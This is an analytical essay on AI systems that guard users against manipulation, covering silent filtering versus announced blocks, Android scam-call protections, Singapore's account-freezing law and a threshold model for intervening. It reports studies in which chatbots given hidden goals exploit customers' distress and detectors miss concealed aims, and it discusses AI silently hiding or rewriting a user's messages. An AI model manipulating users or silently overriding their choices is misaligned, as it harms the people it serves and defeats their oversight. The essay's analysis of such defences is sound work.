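Christiano expected automated systems to look at most messages first and tell him what effect each was meant to have, so that he could respond suitably or not read it. He argued that to pick a manipulative message, an attacker has to predict that it will probably get him to do something for reasons he wouldn't endorse. A defender of similar ability can make the same prediction, then add a caveat or filter the message out. He thought filtering would be a minority of the defence. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that failed attacks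 would carry a penalty.

Dai replied with a harder case. Suppose he tells his AI to talk to Paul in his name, perhaps for years, to convince Paul of some moral theory and get him to spread it to his friends. The AI is also told not to look hostile. Dai asked how Paul's filter would distinguish this from Dai honestly discussing ethics.

Dai could think of one way for a filter to detect that an AI had manipulated him. It might model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. But people change their minds. If Dai came to an unexpected moral view and wanted to tell Paul, his own AI might warn him that saying so would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then be "driven more by what AI filters expect and let pass" than by what people actually think. A bad model could also become permanent, because anyone who proposed improving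 it would look like another attacker.

Christiano said he had a different approach in mind, in which the defender examines a message's likely effects directly, without first modelling the speaker and guessing whether he is malicious. In his view, if a message contains a false claim or leads the reader to a predictable false inference, the ideal response is to explain the error. If it contains a threat, the AI should help the person carry out whatever policy she prefers for dealing with threats.

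Dai answered that the false claim might be a philosophical one, whose error neither Paul nor his AI could find. Christiano responded with a simple model, which has three quantities:

- X is the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment she actually reaches, which the AI can observe.
- X″ is the AI's best guess about X, and the AI acts on it.

An attacker sends a message designed to distort X′, hoping that X″ will move the same way. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attack can't work on average. The AI expects the distortion and discounts it, so the attacker can't predict which way X″ will move.

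Suppose the teacher's AI estimates that on reflection she would put 10% of her savings into the fund. It also knows that messages like the adviser's raise what people say they want by about 30 percentage points, whether the fund is good or bad. If she reads the message and says 40%, the AI has learned nothing about the fund, and its estimate stays at 10%. If she says 55%, the message's usual effect doesn't explain the last 15 points, and the AI should raise its estimate somewhat because she may know something about the fund.

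Christiano listed several complications himself. Nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation. An AI that defers to a person has a more complicated relationship with her than one that only treats her opinion as evidence. Attackers may know things about other people that the defender doesn't.

The last of these turned out to matter most. Christiano imagined an attacker who thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always sends the one that moves Paul furthest towards a chosen conclusion. Every message looks normal, but the errors add up. The defender can see that the messages all push the same way and should grow suspicious after a few of them. With five candidates each time, honest conversation would produce the strongest one ten times in a row about once in ten million tries.

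That calculation requires knowing the other four candidates, and the defender sees only the message that arrives. Christiano conceded that the defender therefore can't always tell whether messages are suspiciously persuasive or good reasoning leads to their conclusion. He thought this problem could arise only where the right answer depends on things other people know but Paul and his AI don't, or where Paul wants to defer to a process involving those people. He also expected people to postpone the hardest moral questions until a less dangerous time, though he worried that they would keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them.

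The concession applies to much of ordinary life, since people talk to each other largely because others know things they don't. The teacher's brother, for example, knows the firm from working there for twenty years. Equal ability isn't enough for the defender if the sender has better information. Current systems don't have equal ability either, since the four automated methods Shen and colleagues tried couldn't track how far a conversation had moved people's beliefs.

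Christiano has the stronger argument on the adviser's message, though, because the AI can look for the fund's closing date and explain what it finds. Dai's objection is strongest on moral and political questions, which can't be settled by checking a register, and where a filter trained on past conversation would treat new ideas as anomalies. The feedback problem makes this worse, since people would learn to say what gets through the filter, and the filter would learn from what they said.

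Christiano's defence needs very little silent filtering, because telling someone a message's intended effect, adding a caveat and explaining an error all give the person context or counter-arguments. His model also protects the AI's guess but doesn't correct the teacher's belief. At 40%, she still wants to invest four times as much as the AI thinks she would on reflection, so one of them will have to persuade or overrule the other.

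### Compared with an announced block

An announced block can leave the teacher with more control than silent filtering, even though blocking sounds harsher. For example, her AI could stop the adviser's message and show her a notice: "I held back a message from your pension adviser because no regulator lists the firm. Tap to read it."

With a visible filter, the original is one tap away. A silent filter may also keep a copy, but that helps little if the reader doesn't know to look for it. Silent rewriting is worse, because the teacher believes she has read the adviser's message. She may answer a sentence he never wrote, and he may draw conclusions about her from her answer.

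She can see the block, check the reason against the regulator's register and undo it before midnight. The AI might have the same reason for filtering silently, but she can't check it because she isn't told. She could undo the filtering as easily as the block, but she is likely to find out about it only after the fund has closed, if at all. The AI will then have made the final decision without her knowledge.

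Discovering silent filtering also damages the teacher's trust in her mail. Once she knows that her AI hides messages without telling her, she has reason to wonder about every silence. If her brother seems not to have replied last week, the AI may have hidden his reply. When the AI tells her that it has blocked a message, the block doesn't raise that doubt about the rest of her mail.

Silent filtering can be more intrusive than an announced block, and usually is when the message comes from someone the recipient knows. But a block she can't lift is far more restrictive than the demotion Piccardi and colleagues tested, since their participants could still reach every demoted post by scrolling. Notices also take attention. If 300 junk messages arrive in a week, 300 notices would be a worse nuisance than the junk, and she would soon stop reading them.

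A silent filter seems reasonable for junk of that kind if she has asked for the filter and can inspect it, because losing one such message rarely matters. But the adviser has been writing to her for three weeks. If the AI is reluctant to show her his message, it can tell her that he wrote and hide the text until she asks for it.

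## Blocking before the message arrives

Holding back a message and showing a notice is a mild block, because the teacher can lift it with a tap. Other blocks are much harder to lift. A protective AI can block a single message, a sender, or something the user herself is trying to do.

If the adviser is honest, she loses something different in each case. When the AI stops one message, she misses it, but the adviser can write again. When it cuts off the adviser, she never hears his answer to the suspicion, and an AI that did this to enough people would produce the isolation that Christiano doubted anyone would accept. When it blocks only the transfer, she can still read and question what the adviser writes, but she can't act on what she decides.

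### Overridable and final blocks

Some blocks let the user continue if she insists, unlike a final block, which stops her however sure she is. ChannelNews' *Google Expands Android Scam Shield For Financial App Calls* describes a warning that appears when there is financial activity on the phone during a suspicious call. The user can end the call, stop sharing her screen, or wait 30 seconds and continue.

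An override is useful when the AI is wrong, but a scammer who is still on the line can talk the user through it and easily keep them talking for 30 seconds. Android handles this better by blocking some settings changes during calls with unknown contacts. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* that users can't turn off Play Protect, which scans for harmful apps, or turn on accessibility services, which can let an app read and operate the screen. Google added developer options, a menu of advanced settings, to these restrictions in December 2026.

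These restrictions apply only during the call, so a user can lift them by hanging up. Hanging up is a small inconvenience on a legitimate call, and it interrupts a scammer's pressure on his victim. He could tell her to hang up, change the setting and wait for him to call back, but she would at least have a minute to think without him.

Users can also switch some protections off in advance. Google's *Use caller ID & spam protection* explains that Android's spam protection is on by default but optional. Sharma reports that users of Advanced Protection, Android's strictest package of security settings, can now pause it for three hours. Both options leave the decision to the user, though a scammer could presumably ask her to turn off or pause the protection.

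### A phone that hangs up on bank impostors

Google announced a further set of Android protections in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors*, describes one that stops apps from turning on call forwarding in the background, which scammers use to intercept one-time passwords. If a scammer persuades the user to dial a forwarding code herself, Android only warns her before the code takes effect. Blocking the code would override her decision, whereas blocking the app does not, because she never chose to forward her calls.

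Google was less cautious about people who pose as a bank. Its "verified financial calls" feature works in four steps.

1. A call comes in that seems to be from the user's bank. Scammers can fake, or "spoof", the number on the screen.
2. The phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. The phone must run Android 11 or later, the bank must take part, and the user must have signed in to the app.
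3. If the check fails, the phone ends the call. It also ends any call from a number that the bank has designated for incoming calls only.
4. A "Security & privacy" notification tells the user that the phone blocked a potentially fraudulent call.

Google has described the third step in two ways. Its *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), which named Revolut, Itaú and Nubank as the first participating banks, says the phone hangs up if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling. Its help page *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* says the phone hangs up if the bank "can't confirm the call is genuine," which could also cover cases where the app fails to respond.

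Suppose 1,000 calls show a bank's number, scammers made 100 of them, and the app fails to respond 2% of the time. Under the first rule the phone ends 98 scam calls and no genuine ones. Under the second it ends all 100 scam calls and 18 genuine ones.

Neither page gives an error rate. A manager at Banco do Brasil told Google that the collaboration had delivered "meaningful results" in preventing fraudulent calls, but the statement Pogorelec quotes contains no figures. Sharma reports that a related feature, which looks for callers impersonating the user's contacts, has flagged more than a million suspected fakes since June, but that count doesn't separate correct flags from false alarms.

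The phone should make few mistakes because it only has to check whether the bank is calling, which the bank should know, and doesn't have to judge whether the caller sounds manipulative. If it wrongly ends a call, the customer can easily ring the bank on the number printed on her card. Missed scams will probably outnumber wrongly blocked calls, because a scammer could call from an ordinary number and say he works for the bank.

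The phone could instead tell the user what it found and let her decide. Monzo, a British bank, already offers something like this. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), a customer who gets a call supposedly from Monzo can open the bank's app to check. But she has to think of this while the caller is hurrying her, and according to the same post, fraudsters convince people under such pressure to disable safeguards and ignore warnings. The main practical argument for a block is that, unlike a warning, it doesn't have to persuade someone the scammer is already influencing.

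When a call seems to come from friends or family, Google warns the user instead of blocking it. Kensinger and Schetrit, who work at Google, give the example of a scammer who uses AI to imitate the user's mother and demands money for an emergency. Android flags the call as a suspected fake. Being more cautious about blocking these calls seems right, because a mother who really is in trouble may get only one chance to call, while a bank can wait for its customer to ring back.

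### Freezing an account against its owner's wishes

Police in Singapore can stop a scam victim from paying the scammer, even if the victim insists. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2025, gives them this power. It covers scams carried out remotely, for example by phone or over the internet. Chua (2025) writes in *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S'pore* that the law is for "stubborn" victims who deny they are being scammed despite the evidence.

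According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer can issue a restriction order only if they reasonably believe that the person will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw money to hand over, or borrow for a scammer's benefit. The officer must also reasonably believe that the order is necessary to protect the person, and other ways of convincing the person must have failed first. These include bringing in relatives, social workers or counsellors, according to Fintech News Singapore.

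If the teacher lived in Singapore, an order would by default go to the country's seven main retail banks and stop her transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. To get money for food and bills, she would have to apply to the police. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it five times by up to 30 days each, for a maximum of 180 days. She could appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order would stay in force during the appeal.

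Police have used the power sparingly. By 15 February 2026 they had issued 12 orders, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). They had lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, two had run out after the fifth extension, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and police approved all ten requests.

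Supporters can point to the record scam losses reported in Firstpost's *Why is Singapore allowing police to take over people's bank accounts?* Better passwords don't help when the account's owner makes the payment. The law also requires police to try persuasion first, and even the extensions are partly for persuasion. The ministry says police might need more time, for example, to gather evidence to show the person or to get help from relatives.

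The obvious objection is that police are restricting someone they don't suspect of any crime, and the regulatory news service Vixio stresses that they can do it without the victim's consent. The orders are also blunt. Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked about milder versions, such as a limit on each transaction or an exception for regular bill payments. The minister, K Shanmugam, replied that banks had said this would require significant changes to their systems, so the government wouldn't prioritise it. That is a weak reason for making an adult ask the police for grocery money under the Nuffield Council's test, which is to use the least intrusive measure that works.

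Another problem is that disagreeing with the police can help bring about the order. Fintech News Singapore lists continued belief in the scammer among the factors that officers consider. A person with good private reasons to trust the payee will also keep believing, and an officer may struggle to tell her from someone a scammer has completely taken in. Officers may consider facts that she or her family provide, which helps if she can explain her reasons.

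Twelve cases are too few to show how well the law works. The ministry's figures don't include how much money the orders saved or whether the two people whose orders ran out went on to pay the scammer. If they did, their orders only delayed the loss by up to six months.

### When a block might protect judgment

In both examples so far, blocking protects the person's money but limits her freedom to judge. A stronger argument for blocking would be that some blocks also protect her judgment. David Strauss's work on free speech in American law provides such an argument.

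Strauss's *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991) named the "persuasion principle". As Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains it, the worry that listeners will be won over to a harmful or even illegal act doesn't entitle a government to limit what someone says. Strauss bases the principle on autonomy. Someone who responds to an argument is making up her own mind, and a government that suppresses the argument interferes with that.

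By the same reasoning, the principle does not protect speech that incites people to break the law immediately, because it gives them no chance to use "the rational processes of deliberation". It also does not protect false statements of fact, which deceive people instead of persuading them. Varat's *Deception and the First Amendment* (2006) observes that theories of free speech based on autonomy tend to support restrictions on deception, although policing deception can itself damage free expression.

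Applied to a protective AI, the argument is that blocking a message that bypasses someone's judgment doesn't deprive her of anything she could have used to judge. A caller posing as the teacher's bank gives her a false belief about who is calling, not a reason to move her money. She may reason sensibly from that belief, but if the phone ends the call, she can keep reasoning from what is true.

This shows that a block can leave her judgment intact, but not that she needs one. If the AI knows that the caller isn't from her bank, it could tell her so and still let the call through. The case for a block therefore depends on whether a warning would come too late or fail. The exception for incitement suggests asking whether the listener has time to think and to hear a reply. A caller who wants a passcode within 30 seconds leaves no time for either. But the adviser's message came in the morning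 and the deadline is midnight, so the AI has most of a day to make its case.

Few messages work only by bypassing the recipient's judgment. The adviser may combine an invented deadline with a true statement about fees, and blocking the message removes both. The more of a message consists of reasons, the more blocking it resembles the censorship that Strauss opposed.

Strauss also accepts that his principle can be overridden if the consequences are severe enough. He grants that it accounts only for wrongs by governments and gives too little weight to comparable wrongs by private parties. The adviser and the company that makes the teacher's AI are both private parties.

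### An authority over what people hear

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher Thomas Scanlon asked what powers citizens could recognise in a state while still regarding themselves as autonomous, rational agents. He answered that such citizens can accept laws about what they do, but consider themselves sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They know they will make mistakes, but still wouldn't let the state restrict what people say to prevent them. Godfrey-Smith quotes and partly defends this answer in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy* (2026).

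Scanlon concluded that two kinds of harm can't help justify a legal restriction on expression:

- the harm to people who come to believe something false because of it;
- the harm done by people who act on it, if the expression contributed only by leading them to think the act was worth doing.

Read literally, this principle would protect the adviser. If he convinces the teacher that the fund is worth buying and she loses her pension, her false belief is a harm of the first kind and her loss is a harm of the second. Scanlon himself wrote in 1978 that the principle was hard to reconcile with laws against deceptive advertising, and he gave up much of the 1972 paper within a decade. Godfrey-Smith thinks the central idea survives if commerce counts as a special setting with a heavier duty of honesty. The principle would then no longer protect fraud, but it would still protect political and religious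 arguments.

Singapore's Act fits Scanlon's principle better than a message filter would. The police restrict what the victim can do with her money, but she can still read everything the scammer sends. Scanlon allowed the state to act against harmful conduct even where it may not control the beliefs behind it. Shiffrin's complaint about substituted judgment still applies, because the money is the victim's own.

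This argument applies less clearly to the teacher's AI, because she chose it. Scanlon's conclusion was about the authority of governments, and he said it was a long step from that conclusion to a right that is violated whenever someone lacks information she needs. Few people would think that asking a secretary to turn away salesmen means giving up one's autonomy. The teacher can tell her AI to do the same, review what it blocked, and replace it if she dislikes the results.

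But she can dismiss a bad assistant only if she can find out that it is bad. If an AI blocks fake bank calls, she can still check its work, for example by asking the bank. But if it decides which views she may hear, it could block the article that would have convinced her to stop using it. She would then be much like Scanlon's citizens, under an authority that controls the evidence about itself.

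Someone other than the user may also have chosen the blocking. Google says that organisations will be able to turn on Advanced Protection for the phones they manage, and a worried son could set up his mother's AI. Godfrey-Smith applies Scanlon's idea to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws, so it would cover an employer that controlled what its staff could hear.

Speakers also have an interest in being heard, and listeners can't waive it for them. Godfrey-Smith points out that enough interference with a message's potential recipients can make it pointless to send. A campaigner loses one listener if one person's AI blocks his arguments, but he loses nearly all of his audience if three companies' assistants handle nearly everyone's messages and all of them block him, even if every user freely chose an assistant.

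### From fake bank calls to political argument

Impersonation is the easiest case for blocking. The caller's identity is a fact that someone else can confirm, and once the user knows he is an impostor, she no longer has a reason to follow his instructions. She also loses very little when the AI blocks a fraud it recognises, such as a message identical to one already used to rob a hundred people.

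The risk of irreversible loss is a separate reason to block, but it supports blocking the payment more than the message. The teacher might lose her pension by sending the money, but not by reading what the adviser wrote. An AI can therefore protect her savings by stopping the transfer and still let her read his messages.

Moral and political arguments are the hardest case. In 1978 Scanlon gave two reasons why laws against false advertising seem acceptable when similar laws against false political or religious claims wouldn't. Advertising has "reasonably clear and objective criteria of truth", and people regard the government as much less partisan between companies than between parties or religions. An AI also lacks clear criteria for judging a view on euthanasia, for example. It may also be less neutral than it looks, because the company behind it has its own interests in debates about taxes,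 elections and the regulation of AI.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that if people could reliably detect dishonesty, the case for protecting deliberate disinformation would fail, because lies undermine the trust that makes discussion worth protecting. But insincerity in politics is hard to detect, and those who would make the decision often have a stake in it. He rejects coercive measures against sincere mistakes more firmly. If anyone could detect falsehood directly, he says, there would be little need to discuss factual questions.

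The urgency is usually lower as well. A voter who changes her mind in May can change it back in June, and in most cases someone has time to reply to the message.

Some political messages contain fraud that the AI can check, such as a fabricated video of a candidate's speech. The AI doesn't need to take a position on her policies to establish that she never gave the speech. It could block the video as an impersonation and still deliver an article that makes the same criticism of her, even if the article is crude or unfair.

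### Three blocks and the five questions

The answers to the five questions depend heavily on what the block stops.

| Question | Ended bank call | Settings locked during a call | Singapore's restriction order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the original still available? | No | Yes, the call goes on | Yes, she can still read every message |
| Is the intervention visible? | Yes, from a notice afterwards | Yes, once she tries to change a setting | Yes |
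| Are checkable reasons given? | Yes, she can ask the bank | Only a general rule about unknown callers | Police must first try to convince her |
| Can it be undone cheaply? | Not during the call, but she can ring the bank | Yes, by hanging up | No |
| Who has the last word? | The bank's app | The user | The Commissioner of Police |

Ending the call does worst on the first question, but that matters little because an impostor's call contains almost nothing she needs. The same result would be a strong reason not to block the adviser, who has written to her for three weeks and may be telling the truth.

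The caller can also tell that the call failed, which is an advantage over silent filtering because a genuine bank employee can then send a message through the app. A scammer can tell too, and may try again from another number.

Reasons can help her decide only if they come before the block, as Singapore's law requires. Google's notice comes after the phone has hung up, so she can use it to check whether hanging up was right, but not to decide whether to take the call.

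A block is easiest to undo when it ends with the pressure that justified it, as the settings lock does. A restriction order can outlast the scam. Police can cancel it early, but the account holder has to convince them that she is no longer at risk. If she was right about the payee from the start, she may never convince them. She regains control of her money when the order reaches its limit, even if no one has changed their mind.

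## Choosing a level: certainty, stakes and the cost of mistakes

Singapore's police issue so few restriction orders that they can look closely at each case, but the teacher's AI has to judge every message she gets, and nearly all of them are honest. Whether it should warn her about a message or block it depends on how likely the message is to be manipulative, how much she could lose, and how much a mistake would harm her.

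### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose 1% of her messages are manipulative, and her AI correctly classifies 95% of the manipulative messages and 95% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are manipulative, and the AI flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest messages, which adds 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

The 1% is the base rate, meaning the share of manipulative messages before the AI examines any of them. It affects how often an alarm is correct as much as the detector's quality does. Among messages in which someone she met online asks her to move money, the base rate might be 30% (an invented figure). About 89% of the same detector's alarms would then be correct. The adviser's message belongs to this narrower group, so the AI shouldn't treat it like a random message from her inbox.

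### How well AI detects manipulation

Detectors have mostly scored well below 95% in recent tests. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had two small language models write ordinary replies and replies with ten kinds of hidden aim, such as promoting a product or playing on the reader's emotions. They then asked larger models to tell them apart. GPT-5.4, given only a general instruction to look for manipulation, wrongly flagged 10% of the ordinary replies and missed 27% of the manipulative ones. If 1% of replies were manipulative, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

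Other models made very different mistakes. OpenAI's o3 flagged only 3% of the ordinary replies but missed 52% of the manipulative ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and flagged 66% of the ordinary ones. Stronger models have appeared since, but a newer model isn't guaranteed to do better. GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than the older GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation. The test was also fairly easy, since the aim of each manipulative reply was obvious and each reply stood alone. A sender who spreads the pressure over three weeks would be harder to catch.

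Training a detector for the task seems to help more than using a larger general model. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied chatbots that advise a company's customers. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 tries. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the smaller sum. Twelve of the 15 models they tested used customers' distress or money troubles in this way.

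Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could tell such exploitation from ordinary sales talk, where guessing would be right half the time. Small models trained for this task reached 79% accuracy from the chatbot's reply alone, and 83% with the customer's message as well. General-purpose models without this training averaged at most 62%.

The trained detectors were much worse at telling whether the company had ordered the push. When the chatbot was told to hide its goal, they scored close to chance on this question, and two human annotators got only 56% and 66% of a small sample right. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data helped a lot. But a detector can learn only from tricks that somebody has collected, so a protective AI has better grounds for saying that a message exploits the teacher's worries than for saying who planned it.

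Accuracy can also drop between the laboratory and real use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose the model behind their barking dog because it agreed with their script 92% of the time, the highest rate among nine candidates. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%.

Following a whole conversation gives the AI more evidence. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues ran, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was told to use them, and 8.8% did when it was only promoting a position. If those rates held for manipulative and honest senders, one cue would raise a 1% suspicion of manipulation to about 3%, and cues in three consecutive replies would raise it to about 29%. But the replies aren't independent, as this calculation assumes, because a blunt but honest adviser will sound pushy every time.

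A good detector can estimate whether someone is manipulating the teacher, but not how much harm will follow. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict from transcripts how far people's beliefs had moved. The most accurate model was off by an average of about 14 points out of 100, and the beliefs had moved by an average of about 16. An AI would do better to judge the possible harm by the size of the transfer than by how persuaded the teacher sounds.

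### A rule for moving up a level

A simple model combines these estimates. For any level of intervention, the net benefit is

p × e × H − (1 − p) × f − a

Here p is the probability that the message is manipulative, given everything the AI knows, and H is the harm the message would do if nobody intervened. The chosen level of intervention prevents a share e of that harm. If the message is honest, intervening does harm f, for example because the teacher misses a good investment. The last term, a, is the teacher's loss of autonomy, which occurs whether or not the AI is right.

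A more intrusive level usually prevents more harm, but it also costs more. If we write Δ for the difference between two levels, moving up is worthwhile when

p × Δe × H > (1 − p) × Δf + Δa

Solving for p gives the rule:

p > (Δf + Δa) / (Δe × H + Δf)

Suppose the teacher is about to send £10,000. All the numbers in this example are invented. A warning prevents half the harm (e = 0.5), costs £5 if the adviser is honest, and doesn't reduce her autonomy. A block that she can't lift prevents 95% of the harm, costs £500 if he is honest, and either way reduces her autonomy by an amount valued at £200. The AI should then prefer the block if p is above 695/4,995, or about 14%. If she is sending only £1,000, p has to be above 695/945, or about 74%.

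The detector in the first example was right in 16% of its alarms. If each alarm concerned £10,000, the AI would block all 590 messages under the rule, although 495 of them were honest. That seems excessive, and part of the problem is that the comparison leaves out the options between a warning and a block. Suppose an overnight hold prevents 70% of the harm, costs £50 if the adviser is honest, and causes a loss of autonomy valued at £20.

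| Move | p must exceed, for £10,000 | p must exceed, for £1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From a warning to a block, with no other option | 14% | 74% |
| From a warning to a hold | 3% | 27% |
| From a hold to a block | 21% | 90% |

At 16%, the hold is now the best choice for £10,000, with a net benefit of about £1,065, compared with £910 for the block and £801 for the warning. A system that offers only warnings and blocks will therefore block too often, which is a practical argument for the Nuffield Council's test of using the least intrusive measure that works.

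A hold also gives the AI time to find out more. Doctors face a similar choice, and *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds. Under this approach, doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. Suppose the AI spends the night checking the fund's registration and closing date, and such checks are right 90% of the time. A bad result would raise its estimate from 16% to about 63%, which is high enough for a block on £10,000. A good result would lower it to about 2%, which justifies only a warning.

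The AI can also ask the teacher. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* discusses when software should act for its user, using a meeting-scheduling system as the example. In a lecture on this approach, Mutlu explains that two threshold probabilities separate doing nothing, asking and acting. If the AI asks the teacher what she knows about the firm, she may mention her brother's twenty years there, which no detector could find in the adviser's message.

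The rule depends on how well the warning works. If the warning prevented only a tenth of the harm instead of half, the bar for moving straight from a warning to a block on £10,000 would fall from 14% to about 8%. A company could therefore justify more blocking by designing worse warnings. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, which used language models in place of human users, manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the second AI explained its concern than when it only announced a risk. People may react differently, but this suggests a company should try to improve its warnings before it turns to blocks.

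The terms also affect one another. Someone who gets five false alarms for every correct one will start to ignore the warnings, which lowers e for later ones. With silent filtering, the AI may never find out which hidden messages were honest, so it can't correct its estimate of p.

### How common manipulation must be for a second AI to help

In the user study by Wachowiak and colleagues, the second AI made advisers with a hidden goal succeed 35.0 percentage points less often, and honest advisers 8.6 points less often. Let q be the share of advisers who have a hidden goal. If every bad decision costs the same, the second AI helps on balance when

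35.0 × q > 8.6 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above 8.6/43.6, or about 20%. In the simulations, the second AI cut manipulators' success by 22.3 points and honest advisers' success by 14.8, so the break-even share is about 40%. The simulated users followed the second AI's advice against manipulators more closely than people did, so the human figure of 20% is the better guide, although it comes from only 120 participants.

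Falling for a manipulator and ignoring an honest adviser rarely do equal harm. If falling for the manipulator is ten times as harmful, the break-even share drops from 20% to about 2%. If ignoring the honest adviser is four times as harmful, it rises to about 50%. The first assumption is more realistic for a pension, because most people who turn down a sound fund can find another. The second may be more realistic for a patient who ignores a correct warning about a medicine.

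The 8.6-point figure also averages mistakes of very different seriousness. Offering an honest coding assistant one file instead of a whole folder does little harm, but it counts as much as hiring the weaker candidate.

Half of the advisers in the study had a hidden goal. If only one in a hundred did, nearly all of the second AI's notes would be about honest people, and users might learn to ignore the notes, which would reduce both their benefit and the damage they do. Turning the second AI on only for certain conversations, such as those about money with a recent acquaintance, would raise the share of manipulators among the advisers it watches.

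### Does autonomy have a price?

The model includes a cost, a, for taking away the teacher's control over her own money, but this cost matters little at high stakes, so under the model she has less say in a decision the more it matters to her. On a £10,000 transfer, the AI blocks instead of warning once the probability of manipulation reaches 14%. If the designers set a for the block to zero instead of £200, that threshold would drop only to 10%. If she were moving £1 million and all the costs, including the £200, stayed the same, the threshold would be about 0.15%. The AI would then block the transfer even if only one such message in 600 were manipulative.

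One fix is to let the costs grow with the stakes. People care more about controlling large decisions, and missing a good investment of £1 million costs more than missing one of £10,000. If f and a rise in proportion to H, the threshold stays at 14% however large the transfer.

A more basic objection is that the user's autonomy limits what the AI may do, so it shouldn't be weighed as one factor among others. Shiffrin's objection to substituted judgment supports this view. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. An AI that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering its user, "however well-intentioned" it is.

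If autonomy is a constraint, the AI first rules out every level that the constraint forbids, whatever p is, and then picks the remaining level with the highest net benefit. Suppose the constraint forbids a final block on a competent adult's payment from her own account. Even if the AI is 99% sure that the adviser is a fraud, it can only warn her, argue with her and hold the transfer overnight.

At 99% certainty, with £10,000 at stake, the block has a net benefit of about £9,200 and the hold about £6,910. Someone who defends this constraint has to accept giving up nearly £2,300 of net benefit, much as a hospital that respects a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood accepts that the patient may die.

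Under the constraint, p still matters because the AI has to work out what she has chosen. If the adviser is a fraud, she has decided to invest her savings, not to give them to a thief. Stopping her long enough to tell her about the fraud doesn't override her decision, just as stopping Mill's walker at the rotten bridge doesn't override the walker's. But if she has read the evidence and still wants to pay, a higher estimate of p no longer justifies a refusal by the AI.

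Few people would defend keeping such a constraint no matter how much harm resulted. A milder version allows exceptions when the expected harm is extreme, but then somebody has to decide what counts as extreme, and the constraint starts to resemble a very strong consideration to be weighed against others. Singapore's Act is an example of this milder version, since it allows a freeze only as a last resort.

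The teacher can also lift the constraint herself, for example by telling her AI in advance to block payments to people she has met online. She might allow silent filtering for bulk mail but forbid it for personal letters, even if the AI is 99% sure one is manipulative. She sets the limits when nobody is hurrying her, and the AI weighs harms and benefits within them, which seems the best way to combine the two views.

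### Vulnerable users

Most terms in the model favor stepping in sooner when a person is ill, grieving or short of money. She may lose more and find a warning harder to act on, and manipulators may seek her out. Detectors also protect her less well. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained missed 15% to 29% of the exploitative replies from openly available models when customers mentioned a vulnerability, such as distress or money trouble. They missed 8% to 16% when customers said the opposite, for example that money was no problem. This may be because kind and exploitative replies both mention the customer's troubles, so they share many words.

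Jiang and colleagues suggest a lower threshold for flagging such replies or having a human review them. That makes sense for flags, which do little harm when they are wrong, but it would be much harder to justify for blocks, because a false alarm may also do more harm to a vulnerable person. A lonely man whose AI blocks an honest new friend loses more than someone with a busy social life would.

The AI also has to work out who is vulnerable, which raises the base-rate problem again. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. If a detector were right 95% of the time, both when severe vulnerability was present and when it was absent, only about 6% of the conversations it flagged would involve a severely vulnerable person. If those flags led to blocking, most of the people who lost control over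 their messages would not be severely vulnerable.

Shen and colleagues note that an acceptable nudge can become wrong when the person is vulnerable, the difference in power is large, or the action is hard to reverse. They are describing manipulation, but the same test applies to protection. An AI that reads all of a frightened person's messages has a lot of power over her, so her vulnerability is a reason to be more careful about the AI as well as the sender. Letting her choose stronger protection, or name a relative for the AI to consult, avoids some of the guesswork. The AI could offer these options to every user, without first deciding who is vulnerable.

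### Many small interventions

The model treats each message separately and counts a warning as no loss of autonomy. It therefore counts a thousand warnings as no loss either, which can't be right if they change whom the teacher trusts.

Suppose an AI wrongly flags 2% of honest messages to a user from people she doesn't know yet, and each new acquaintance writes to her 20 times. If the mistakes are independent, about a third of honest newcomers will be flagged at least once. Her old friends won't be flagged, because the AI already knows them. Each flag is easy to dismiss, but over a few years she may make fewer new friends than she otherwise would have, without being able to trace the difference to any single flag.

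Sharma and colleagues describe how the effects of a distorted belief could compound. Someone who acts on the belief ends up in circumstances that reflect it, and she makes her next decision from there. They rated fewer than one in 1,000 conversations as having severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. But users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. The study concerned assistants in general, but it suggests that a company couldn't rely on customer satisfaction to show that its protective AI was leaving customers' judgment alone.

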